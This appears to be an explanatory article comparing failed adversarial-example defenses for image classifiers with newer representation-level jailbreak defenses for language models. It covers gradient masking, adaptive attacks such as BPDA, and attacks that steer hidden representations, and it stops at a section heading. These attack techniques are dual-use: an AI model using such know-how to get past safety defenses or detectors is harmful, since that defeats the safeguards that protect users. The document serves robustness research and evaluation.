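# Do representation-level defenses repeat the history of broken adversarial-example defenses?

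## Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and the question at issue

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-known examples are images. Changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an image classifier (a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers proposed many defenses for image classifiers and reported near-complete robustness for a good number of them. Most failed once other researchers designed attacks against each specific defense.

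Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have a related weakness. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, but users find inputs, known as jailbreaks, that get the forbidden content anyway. Representation-level defenses, a new family that dates from 2024, change or monitor the numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and answering it. Older defenses dealt only with the text going in or coming out. Researchers disagree on whether the new defenses will be broken as earlier defenses against adversarial examples were.

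### How small changes fool a classifier

Write an image x as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, let y be its correct label, and let c(x) be the label that the classifier gives it. A changed image x + δ is an adversarial example if

|δ| ≤ ε and c(x + δ) ≠ y.

Here |δ| is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the attacker's budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the same definition but allows any measure of similarity in place of the largest pixel change. The change is bounded because a small enough change should leave the content of the picture alone, so that y is still the right answer and any other label is a mistake. A common budget is 8/255. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move each one by up to eight steps.

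To find a suitable δ, attackers borrow a tool from training. When developers train a network, they compute a loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong, and then its gradient with respect to the network's weights, which tells them how to adjust each weight to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input. That gradient has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

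δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

Every pixel value changes by the full budget, increasing where the gradient is positive and decreasing where it is negative. Later attacks take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each, and bring the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used between 100 and 10,000 such steps in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

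It may seem odd that changes this small should matter at all. Take a small color image, 32 pixels by 32 with three color values each, which makes 3,072 values. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds everything up and decides by the resulting score, and suppose every weight has size 0.01. Moving one value by 8/255 shifts the score by about 0.0003, which is nothing. But the attacker chooses the direction of each move to match the sign of its weight, so all the shifts add:

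3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, that is enough to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer from 40 to 64 percent. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.017, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. In general, the adversarial shift is ε·m·n for n input values and an average weight size m, so it grows with the number of values even though no single value changes by a larger amount.

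Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent when the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible but leaves the digits easy for people to read. They thought the main cause of adversarial examples was that neural networks behave almost linearly, but that claim is too strong for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and found that the original image and its adversarial version lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function was less linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. So the sum above shows how tiny changes can accumulate, but it is only part of the explanation.

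### Representations and jailbreaks

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its result to that vector (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). The vector at a given layer and position is called a representation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as h(x), a function of the input x. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers up to that point have added.

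Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. If φ is such a direction, φ·h(x) roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Where it holds, a probe (a small classifier trained on representations) can detect the concept from the model's internal state.

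Language models generate one token at a time and take each new token as input before generating the next. A model therefore has representations of its own answer as well as of the prompt, and its representations of the answer depend on the prompt and on all the tokens generated so far. Representation-level defenses rely on a harm representation, an internal state or set of states that the model is supposed to pass through whenever it produces harmful output.

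A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its developer has forbidden. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US standards agency NIST, define it in much the same way, as an attack by the user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. (Prompt injection is something else: there a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf.)

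The definition of a jailbreak sets no limit ε on how far the input can be changed. An altered photograph of a cat must still look like a cat, because otherwise the new label would not be an error, but a jailbreak need not resemble any original and can be as long and strange as the attacker likes. Success is also harder to determine. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wrong label is a plain fact, while "harmful" has no formal definition and somebody has to judge each answer. Text is also discrete, so a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. This makes gradients a poorer guide for finding attacks, and skilled people still find jailbreaks that automated searches miss.

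### What the attacker knows and how evaluators count successes

A claim that a defense "works" means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For example, an attacker on an image classifier might know everything about the network, be able to change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and want any wrong label. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one no experiment could refute the claim. They also hold attackers to the threat model, so someone who breaks a defense by exceeding the stated limits has learned something useful but has not refuted the claim.

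In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights and activations, and so can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's token probabilities or only the finished text. Most real attackers of a commercial chatbot don't have white-box access. Evaluators still use white-box attacks because a defense that survives them should also survive weaker attackers, and because security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy will learn how a system works.

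Attackers with the same access can use it differently. A static attack predates the defense or was chosen without regard to it; a typical example is a list of jailbreaks from last year's papers. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes with knowledge of the defense. Even an attacker with access to all the weights may run a standard attack with its standard settings, and that attack may fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Carlini and colleagues consider such tests to be "of very limited utility". One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, which no number of failed attacks can establish.

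Papers on image classifiers usually report accuracy under attack. Papers on language models report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden output. Both measures depend on which attacks the evaluator tried. Evaluators normally cannot compute the worst possible input for a large network, so the measured robustness is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

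*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems with attack success rates. The rate is the share of requests for which an attack succeeds, however many tries the attacker gets at each. If each try has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, and the evaluator counts a request as a success when any of 392 tries works, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98 percent. One published comparison did give its own attack 392 tries per request and the rival attack only one. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues put plain requests to a Llama 2 chat model fifty times each, with no jailbreak, and reached a success rate of 83 percent. An earlier study had reported 88 percent for the best jailbreak it tested on that model, though with a different judge.

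The judge, usually another language model, makes mistakes as well. If it recognizes a share TPR of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, then a true success rate α appears on average as

TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Two systems with the same true rate of 50 percent can have measured rates of 60 and 46 percent, even when the judge labels 80 percent of each system's answers correctly. Small differences between rates from different papers are therefore weak evidence.

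### The two arguments

The skeptic argues from the record of earlier defenses, using three premises drawn mostly from Nasr et al. and Rando et al.

1. *Defenses for image classifiers with excellent reported results mostly fell to adaptive attacks.* Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, in which the gradients no longer point toward adversarial examples that still exist; the three researchers broke six of these completely and one in part. Two years later Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, described breaking thirteen more with three colleagues. The main exception was adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case inputs that it searches for anew as training goes on.

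2. *The model computes every representation from an input that the attacker controls, so moving the defense inside the model does not remove the problem.* Whoever chooses x also has a say in h(x). Rando and colleagues add a precedent: researchers once detected adversarial images by methods similar to those now in use on language models, and newer attacks got past the detectors.

3. *Researchers tested the new defenses by similarly weak means, so readers should discount the robustness they reported.* Nasr and colleagues complain that most evaluations of language-model defenses reuse a fixed set of old attack prompts, or run a general-purpose automated attack on a small budget without adapting it to the defense. In their view the practice is worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

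Defenders of the new methods reply that the record of broken defenses concerns a different kind of problem. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the best-known of these methods, makes the main case for this view.

1. *Forbidden outputs are the same whatever the input.* An image classifier must be able to answer "guacamole", since some pictures do show guacamole; the answer is wrong only when the picture shows, say, a cat. Instructions for building explosives are forbidden after every prompt. (The example comes from Rando and colleagues, who present it as a view opposed to their own.) A defender then has no need to foresee all the prompts that might lead to a harmful output, and has only to cover the outputs, which Zou and colleagues take to be a well-defined set.

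2. *Producing those outputs requires internal states that do not depend on the attack.* Zou and colleagues write that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". They also point to the length of the process. A classifier gives its answer once, but a harmful text takes many steps to write, and the attacker has to keep control through all of them while the defense can interrupt at any one.

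3. *Training can disable those states from examples of harmful output alone.* For models that already refuse harmful requests, Zou and colleagues took pairs of request and harmful answer, deleted the request and kept the answer. They then trained the model by representation rerouting, which pushes its representations of such answers away from what they were before, and used ordinary conversations alongside to preserve its other abilities. The method needs no examples of jailbreaks. If it works as they intend, it should also stop attacks that nobody has invented yet.

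Both sides can accept that h(x) depends on x. They disagree about whether an attacker can use that dependence to reach a harmful output through states that the training did not disable. The skeptic expects a determined search to find a way, as it did with image classifiers. The defender expects either that no way exists or that training can block it. The complaint about weak tests is partly a separate issue, since a poor evaluation can make a defense look stronger than it is, whether or not the defense works.

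## Gradient masking and the image-classifier defenses that failed

The skeptic's first premise is about history, and many defenses have certainly been broken. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) reports that he has broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. For the comparison with language models, the reasons for failure matter more than the count. Many of these defenses made adversarial examples harder to find by the usual method without removing them.

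### How a gradient becomes useless

Suppose a classifier has a single input x, the brightness of one pixel, between 0 and 1. It rounds x to one decimal place and subtracts 0.55 to get a score, then outputs "light" if the score is positive and "dark" otherwise. At x = 0.54, the rounded value is 0.5, so the score is −0.05 and the output is "dark".

An attacker who wants the other answer computes the gradient of the score with respect to x. Both 0.539 and 0.541 round to 0.5, so the score is flat around 0.54 and the gradient is zero. A gradient attack therefore never changes x. Yet adding 0.02 to x gives 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and makes the score positive, so the answer becomes "light".

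If we remove the rounding and compare x directly with 0.55, the answers stay the same, because every input below 0.55 used to round to 0.5 or less and every input above it to 0.6 or more. The rounding step flattened the slope that leads to the adversarial examples but removed none of them.

This is gradient masking, a term that Nicolas Papernot and five colleagues introduced in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Masked gradients can be zero, but *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) also includes gradients that are too noisy or that point in the wrong direction. It shows that masking can distort robustness estimates as well as hinder attacks. The CLEVER score uses a network's gradients to estimate how large a change an attacker would need, and a staircase function much like the rounding step makes that estimate too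 high.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that a defense's design makes unavoidable, as rounding does. Masking can also arise during training. A network without any such component may learn weights whose gradients point the wrong way, because this also makes the attacks used in training fail.

A robust classifier has fewer adversarial examples within the attacker's budget. For an input at 0.54 and a budget of 0.02, its boundary between the two answers would have to lie above 0.56. A weak test cannot distinguish a masked classifier from a robust one, because the attack fails on both. A better test is to try x = 0.56 directly, which breaks the rounding classifier without using a gradient. For a large network, Papernot and his colleagues trained a substitute model and computed adversarial examples on it. Many of these also fooled the original network,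 because masking had hidden its weakness but not removed it.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case began with Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Their defense changes how a network turns its final scores, called logits, into probabilities. A standard network uses the softmax function, here with an extra number T, the temperature:

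p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the logit for label i. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, say T = 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A second network then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. When the second network goes into use, the defender sets T back to 1.

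On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89 percent to 0.45 percent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, it cut the rate from 87.89 percent to 5.11 percent. Papernot and colleagues attributed these drops to a smoother model, and reported that distillation could shrink the gradients attackers use by a factor of 10³⁰.

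Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a more mundane explanation. Training at T = 100 divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger. In their reimplementation, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. When T is set back to 1, the logits are no longer divided, and the softmax saturates. With two labels whose logits differ by 5, the slope of the probability is about 0.0066. If the logits differ by 500, the slope is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

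An attacker can bypass the softmax and use the gradients of the logits. But the standard attack of the time gave a change in a logit from −100 to −90 the same weight as a change from 10 to 0, although only the second affects the output. Distillation made such mismatches much larger.

To fix this, Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again when computing the gradient. Dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which is largest, so the network's answers and its adversarial examples stay the same. With this and two smaller changes, the attack produced the wrong label it was targeting on 96.4 percent of the digits and altered 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86 percent of the time against an ordinary network. The comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack on distilled networks, but it shows no benefit from distillation. Later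 that year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three new attacks that succeeded every time on both kinds of network.

The original evaluation correctly showed that one attack failed, but it did not establish why. Carlini and Wagner advised anyone proposing a defense to find out why an attack fails, since the cause may be superficial and a small change to the attack may get around it.

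### Nine defenses from one conference

By 2018, attacks with many gradient steps had become a standard test, and new defenses appeared to withstand them. Athalye and two colleagues examined all nine defenses accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Because they did not select papers that looked weak, their result is a fair estimate of how often such claims held up at a leading conference.

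They attacked each defense within its own threat model. Most of these threat models allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.031, about 8/255. Cascade adversarial training was claimed to be robust only to changes of up to 0.015, and for two defenses the limit applied to the average change over the whole image.

| Defense | How it works | Gradient problem | Images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
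| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs with unusual hidden-layer activations | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
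| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the closest one a generator can produce | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on worst-case changes | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
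| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples from an earlier model | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The first seven defenses in the table relied on obfuscated gradients, and Defense-GAN is the only one of them that Athalye and colleagues did not break completely. Accuracies of 5 and 9 percent are no better than guessing among ten classes. The failures are slightly less damning for two reasons. The developers of local intrinsic dimensionality offered it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. Thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend were measured without the adversarial training that their developers proposed to combine with them.

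**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step in the defense has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding is a more elaborate version of the rounding example. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000 and a slightly different value into the same row. Its developers built an attack designed for it, which left the model with 50 percent accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues answered with a method they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network: a forward pass that works out the answer, and a backward pass that traces how each step affected it. The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass. On the backward pass, a smooth function that behaves roughly like the awkward step takes its place. If that step is g and its output stays close to its input, then the simplest stand-in is the identity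 function, and

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x).

In the rounding example, the forward pass at x = 0.54 still gives 0.5 and the answer "dark". On the backward pass, the attacker pretends the rounded value rises one for one with x. The gradient is then 1 instead of 0, so the attack increases x. One step of 0.02 takes x to 0.56, and the next forward pass, which uses the real rounding, gives "light".

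The gradient is only approximate, so the attack usually needs more steps. The substitution has to stay on the backward pass, because when Athalye and colleagues also used the smooth function on the forward pass, the attack became far weaker or failed. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each sharp jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, and accuracy fell to 1 percent at half the usual perturbation budget and to 0 at the full budget.

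**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that make random choices whenever they process an image. One defense enlarged each picture by a random amount and placed it at random within a frame. A gradient computed for one size and position may be of little use for the next, and a change that fools the network once may fail a moment later. The attacker's answer is to look for a change that works on average over the random choices t:

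gradient of E[f(t(x))] = E[gradient of f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · (sum of the gradients for k random draws).

The developers of random resizing had called an attack over many random patterns computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left 32.8 percent accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to zero by averaging gradients over random patterns, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Stochastic activation pruning, which its developers had tested with a single gradient step, failed when the attack averaged gradients over ten random draws at each step.

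**Vanishing and exploding gradients** appear when a defense runs a long loop before it classifies the input. The gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per round. If each factor is one half, 100 rounds shrink the gradient to about 10⁻³⁰, and if each factor is 2, they enlarge it to about 10³⁰. Defense-GAN has such a loop. Its generator G is a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit, and the loop searches for the z whose picture is closest to the input. The classifier receives only that picture.

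Here the attacker uses reparameterization, which means searching over a different variable. The attacker looks directly for a z such that G(z) resembles the original digit but the classifier mislabels it. A perfect search by the defense would return G(z) unchanged, so the attacker can skip the search loop and compute gradients through G alone. This always worked against an idealized Defense-GAN, with changes less than 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network. It did not work against the real Defense-GAN, because the defense's imperfect search returned a different image. Athalye and colleagues instead used a stand-in for the defense on the backward pass and succeeded on 45 percent of images, which is why the table shows 55 percent accuracy. They also used a stand-in for PixelDefend, reducing its accuracy from the reported 46 percent to 9 percent.

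### Five warning signs and their limits

Some of the developers had masked their gradients without knowing it. Athalye and colleagues therefore listed five results that should make a reader suspicious:

1. *One-step attacks beat iterative attacks.* An attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
2. *Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.* Extra access should never make an attack weaker. Adversarial examples copied from another model cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained thermometer model to 67 percent, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80.
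3. *Unbounded attacks do not reach 100 percent success.* An attacker who may change the image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else. Even a budget of 0.5 per pixel value is enough to turn every image into the same plain gray, and then no classifier can do better than guess.
4. *Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.* A directed search should not lose to luck.
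5. *A larger budget does not raise the success rate.* Every change that a small budget permits is also open to an attacker with a large one.

The rounding classifier shows the last three. The gradient attack at 0.54 fails with any budget, but the classifier mislabels a quarter of random points between 0.52 and 0.56.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list of five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defense did not rely on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add during training. Its developers had found none of the five signs. In one experiment on 100 ImageNet classes, an adversarially trained network kept 50.94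 percent accuracy under a ten-step attack without the noise and 60.60 percent with it. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50 percent, about six points lower than without it.

The list of three kinds of obfuscated gradient is also incomplete. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports masking from label smoothing, a common technique that trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the right label. This masking involves no shattered, random or vanishing gradients. So a warning sign is good evidence that a test went wrong, but the absence of all five is little evidence that the defense works.

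### Why adversarial training survived

Adversarial training is an old idea. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried it in 2014. The version that Athalye and colleagues failed to break comes from Aleksander Madry and four colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small on the training images. Theirs looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each image within the budget:

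min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

In the inner problem the attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage, and in the outer problem the defender chooses weights that keep even this damage small. Madry and his colleagues approximated the inner problem with an ordinary gradient attack. For CIFAR-10 they started from a random point within the budget of 8 (on the scale from 0 to 255) and took seven steps of size 2. They then updated the weights on the resulting images and ran a new attack on the changed network before the next update.

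This procedure depends on a usable gradient, because the network learns nothing from training attacks that make no progress. Athalye and colleagues found that gradient attacks on the trained network behaved as they should and succeeded no more often than Madry and colleagues had claimed, leaving 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Madry and colleagues had also tested for every warning sign on the list.

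Adversarial training can fail when the attack used in training is weak. Papernot and his colleagues found in 2016 that a model trained on small changes (ε = 0.15) still misclassified up to 71.25 percent of the adversarial examples they computed on a substitute model. They attributed this to gradient masking. When training used changes twice as large, the substitute attack stopped working. Thermometer encoding had a similar problem. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 percent accuracy, but their training attack had to use the encoding's broken gradient. Against an attack that avoided this problem, the combination's accuracy was 30 percent, well below that of adversarial training alone.

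Even where it works, the method has limits. A model that keeps 47 percent accuracy under attack still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images. Training takes far more computation, because a seven-step attack adds seven forward and backward passes through the network to each update. Robustness to small changes in every pixel carries over only partly to other changes, such as large ones in a few pixels. The model also gets worse at classifying unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust CIFAR-10 models were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on these images than conventionally trained models of the same design.

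Robust accuracy has improved since 2018, but slowly. In April 2026, a 2019 method with 59.53 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255 still ranked 36th on RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) put the best robust accuracy at the time at just over 70 percent, while the best accuracy on unaltered images was close to 100 percent. The robust models in *VanillaBench*, two years later, range from 27 to 64 percent, all below the 2024 record. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes four years of almost no progress on this benchmark, in a field that had produced about nine thousand papers.

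These percentages are upper bounds. Most come from AutoAttack, a standard package of automated attacks, and *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) presents a newer attack that succeeded more often on 54 of 60 CIFAR-10 models.

Part of the remaining gap may be due to the benchmark rather than the models. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to how accuracy under attack changes with model size, data and computing power, and the curves level off at about 90 percent. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90 percent too. Some attacks stayed within the budget but changed the image so much that the original label no longer fit. The human study was small and does not explain the gap between 70 and 90 percent, but it suggests that 100 percent is the wrong target for this benchmark.

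### Better evaluations, similar results

After 2018, the developers of defenses took the criticism seriously. The share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The paper also describes in full how Carlini and three colleagues broke the thirteen further defenses, reducing the robustness of each below its reported level with tools that the developers could have used themselves.

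Masking was only one of the causes. Five of the cases show the range:

| Defense | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy left | What was wrong with the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | The network's output jumps constantly, which makes local gradients useless |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Rounding errors in the computation ruined the gradients |
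| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | The attack stopped after ten steps |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | It averaged the results of failed attacks instead of the gradients |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | The attack pursued a goal that did not match success |

k-Winners-Take-All is designed to mask the gradient. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input can switch many neurons on or off and make the gradient jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. Adversarial training had added almost no protection to the defense, presumably because the same jumps disrupted the attack used in training.

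Ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, showed no visible gradient masking. The attack had stopped too early. Tripling its step size cut accuracy from 48 to 26 percent, and running 250 steps instead of ten brought it to 10 percent. Repeated attempts and a second type of attack eliminated the remaining accuracy.

Asymmetrical adversarial training is the most instructive of the five because Tramèr and colleagues expected it to be robust. It was simple, and its developers had tested it with an adaptive attack that looked sensible. The defense uses one detector per class, and the developers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors together. It could therefore raise the right detector's score just as much, without changing the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, which reduced accuracy to 37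 percent. That is lower than plain adversarial training achieves, but far from zero.

The sample has a bias that the 2018 study avoided. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas and left out papers they thought would fail for the same reason as one already chosen. They kept every defense they had chosen, whatever the result. Thirteen failures out of thirteen is therefore not an estimate of how often defenses fail, but it does show that a defense can fail even after its own developers have tested it with adaptive attacks.

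Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any automated tool could adequately test whether a defense is robust. AutoAttack's creators had tested it on four of the same defenses, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. Even an attack adapted to one defense is therefore only a first check on another.

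Researchers kept making the old mistakes. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted Sabre, a defense that cleans up an image before classifying it. Its developers claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29 to 11 percent. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, changed one line of their test code and reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

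The faulty line was a backward-pass stand-in, the tool that Athalye and colleagues had introduced against shattered gradients. Sabre's cleaning step already had a useful gradient, and the stand-in replaced it with a worse one. The developers responded with a new version that rounded CIFAR-10 pixel values to one decimal, as in the one-pixel classifier example. They wrote their own rounding function so that it would have a gradient, but the gradient was negative almost everywhere. At x = 0.54, an attacker following it would have made the pixel darker. This time Carlini added a stand-in, and the attack succeeded on every image, though he had to train the model himself from the developers' code.

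A third version rounded the values in a different place and seemed to keep 90 percent accuracy under attack. When Carlini ignored the rounding during the attack, accuracy fell to zero. The fourth version had no rounding, and the developers' attack raised the model's accuracy to 100 percent. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4 percent.

The published paper's own results showed that something was wrong. It reported more than 60 percent accuracy on MNIST with a budget of 0.5, which the gray-image argument rules out. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.57 percent without an attack to 95.68 percent under one. The developers explained that Sabre improves accuracy by removing noise. Carlini replied that, in that case, an attack that did nothing would have been stronger than theirs. The developers also told him that Sabre was meant to resist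 only the attacks in the paper, not future ones.

Expert reviewers missed the standard warning signs six years after their publication, on the problem researchers understand best. This case involved plain bugs as well as masking, and one case cannot show how common such errors still are. Carlini says in his talk that he can tell within two days whether a defense for image classifiers works, but he doubts anyone can do this for a language model. He allows that language models may turn out to be easier to defend, because text gives an attacker fewer possible inputs than images do. However, he expects it to be much harder to find out whether a defense has succeeded.

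## Image-classifier defenses that used hidden layers

The skeptic's second premise is that moving a defense inside the model does not remove the problem, because the model computes every representation from an input the attacker controls. Image classifiers are a close precedent. From 2017 on, several groups built defenses that read a network's hidden layers, and other researchers tried to get past them.

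### What an attacker can do to a hidden state

In the earlier sum over 3,072 pixel values, tiny changes added up to a shift of 0.96 in a classifier's score. A neuron in the first hidden layer also multiplies pixel values by weights and adds up the results, so an attacker can shift it in the same way. For deeper layers the attacker needs a gradient. Suppose a detector computes a score D from the hidden state h(x). By the chain rule of calculus,

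gradient of D with respect to x = Jᵀ · (gradient of D with respect to h),

where J is a table of how fast each entry of h(x) changes with each pixel value. An attacker with white-box access can compute this in the same way as the gradient of the loss, and can then lower D while pushing the classifier toward a wrong answer.

This lets the attacker influence h(x), but a budget of ε limits them to the states h(x + δ) with |δ| ≤ ε, which may not include the one they need.

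Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, measured how far this influence goes. They took pairs of photographs from different classes, a source s and a guide g, and changed the source until its representation resembled the guide's. In one pair the source was a car and the guide was a dog. Writing h_k for the representation at layer k, they solved

minimize ‖h_k(x) − h_k(g)‖² over x, subject to |x − s| ≤ 10/255.

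The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The problem doesn't use labels. The limit of 10/255 kept the change practically invisible.

They mostly used CaffeNet, a standard network of the time, and targeted its last hidden layer, which holds 4,096 numbers. On average, the changed image's distance from the guide was 12 percent of the source's original distance. In a test on 100 random pairs, the network gave the changed image the guide's label 95 times and never the source's. In 71 percent of pairs, the three training images closest to the changed image were also the three closest to the guide.

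A detector might still catch such images if their representations differed from those of real photographs. Sabour and colleagues tested for this in two ways and found that the changed images fitted in among the guide's natural neighbors. Images from an ordinary attack, which aims only at a wrong label, fitted in less well. An attacker who targets a hidden layer directly can therefore avoid leaving the traces that ordinary attacks leave there.

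The attack's control over hidden layers was far from complete. At the second convolutional layer, close to the input, the same budget removed only about a third of the distance between the source and the guide. Even when the attack succeeded at the last hidden layer, the early layers still resembled the source more than the guide. The attack sometimes needed visible changes to handwritten digits and low-resolution photographs. Images made for one network fooled other networks 54 percent of the time, but those networks usually didn't give the guide's label, so precise control seems to depend on white-box access.

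The cause is also unclear. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its straight-line approximation around the source image, the changes this produced removed no more than a fifth of the distance, so the simple sum doesn't fully explain this either. A CaffeNet with suitable random weights was as easy to steer at the last hidden layer as the trained one, which suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from the network's structure rather than from what it has learned.

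### Three detectors that read hidden layers

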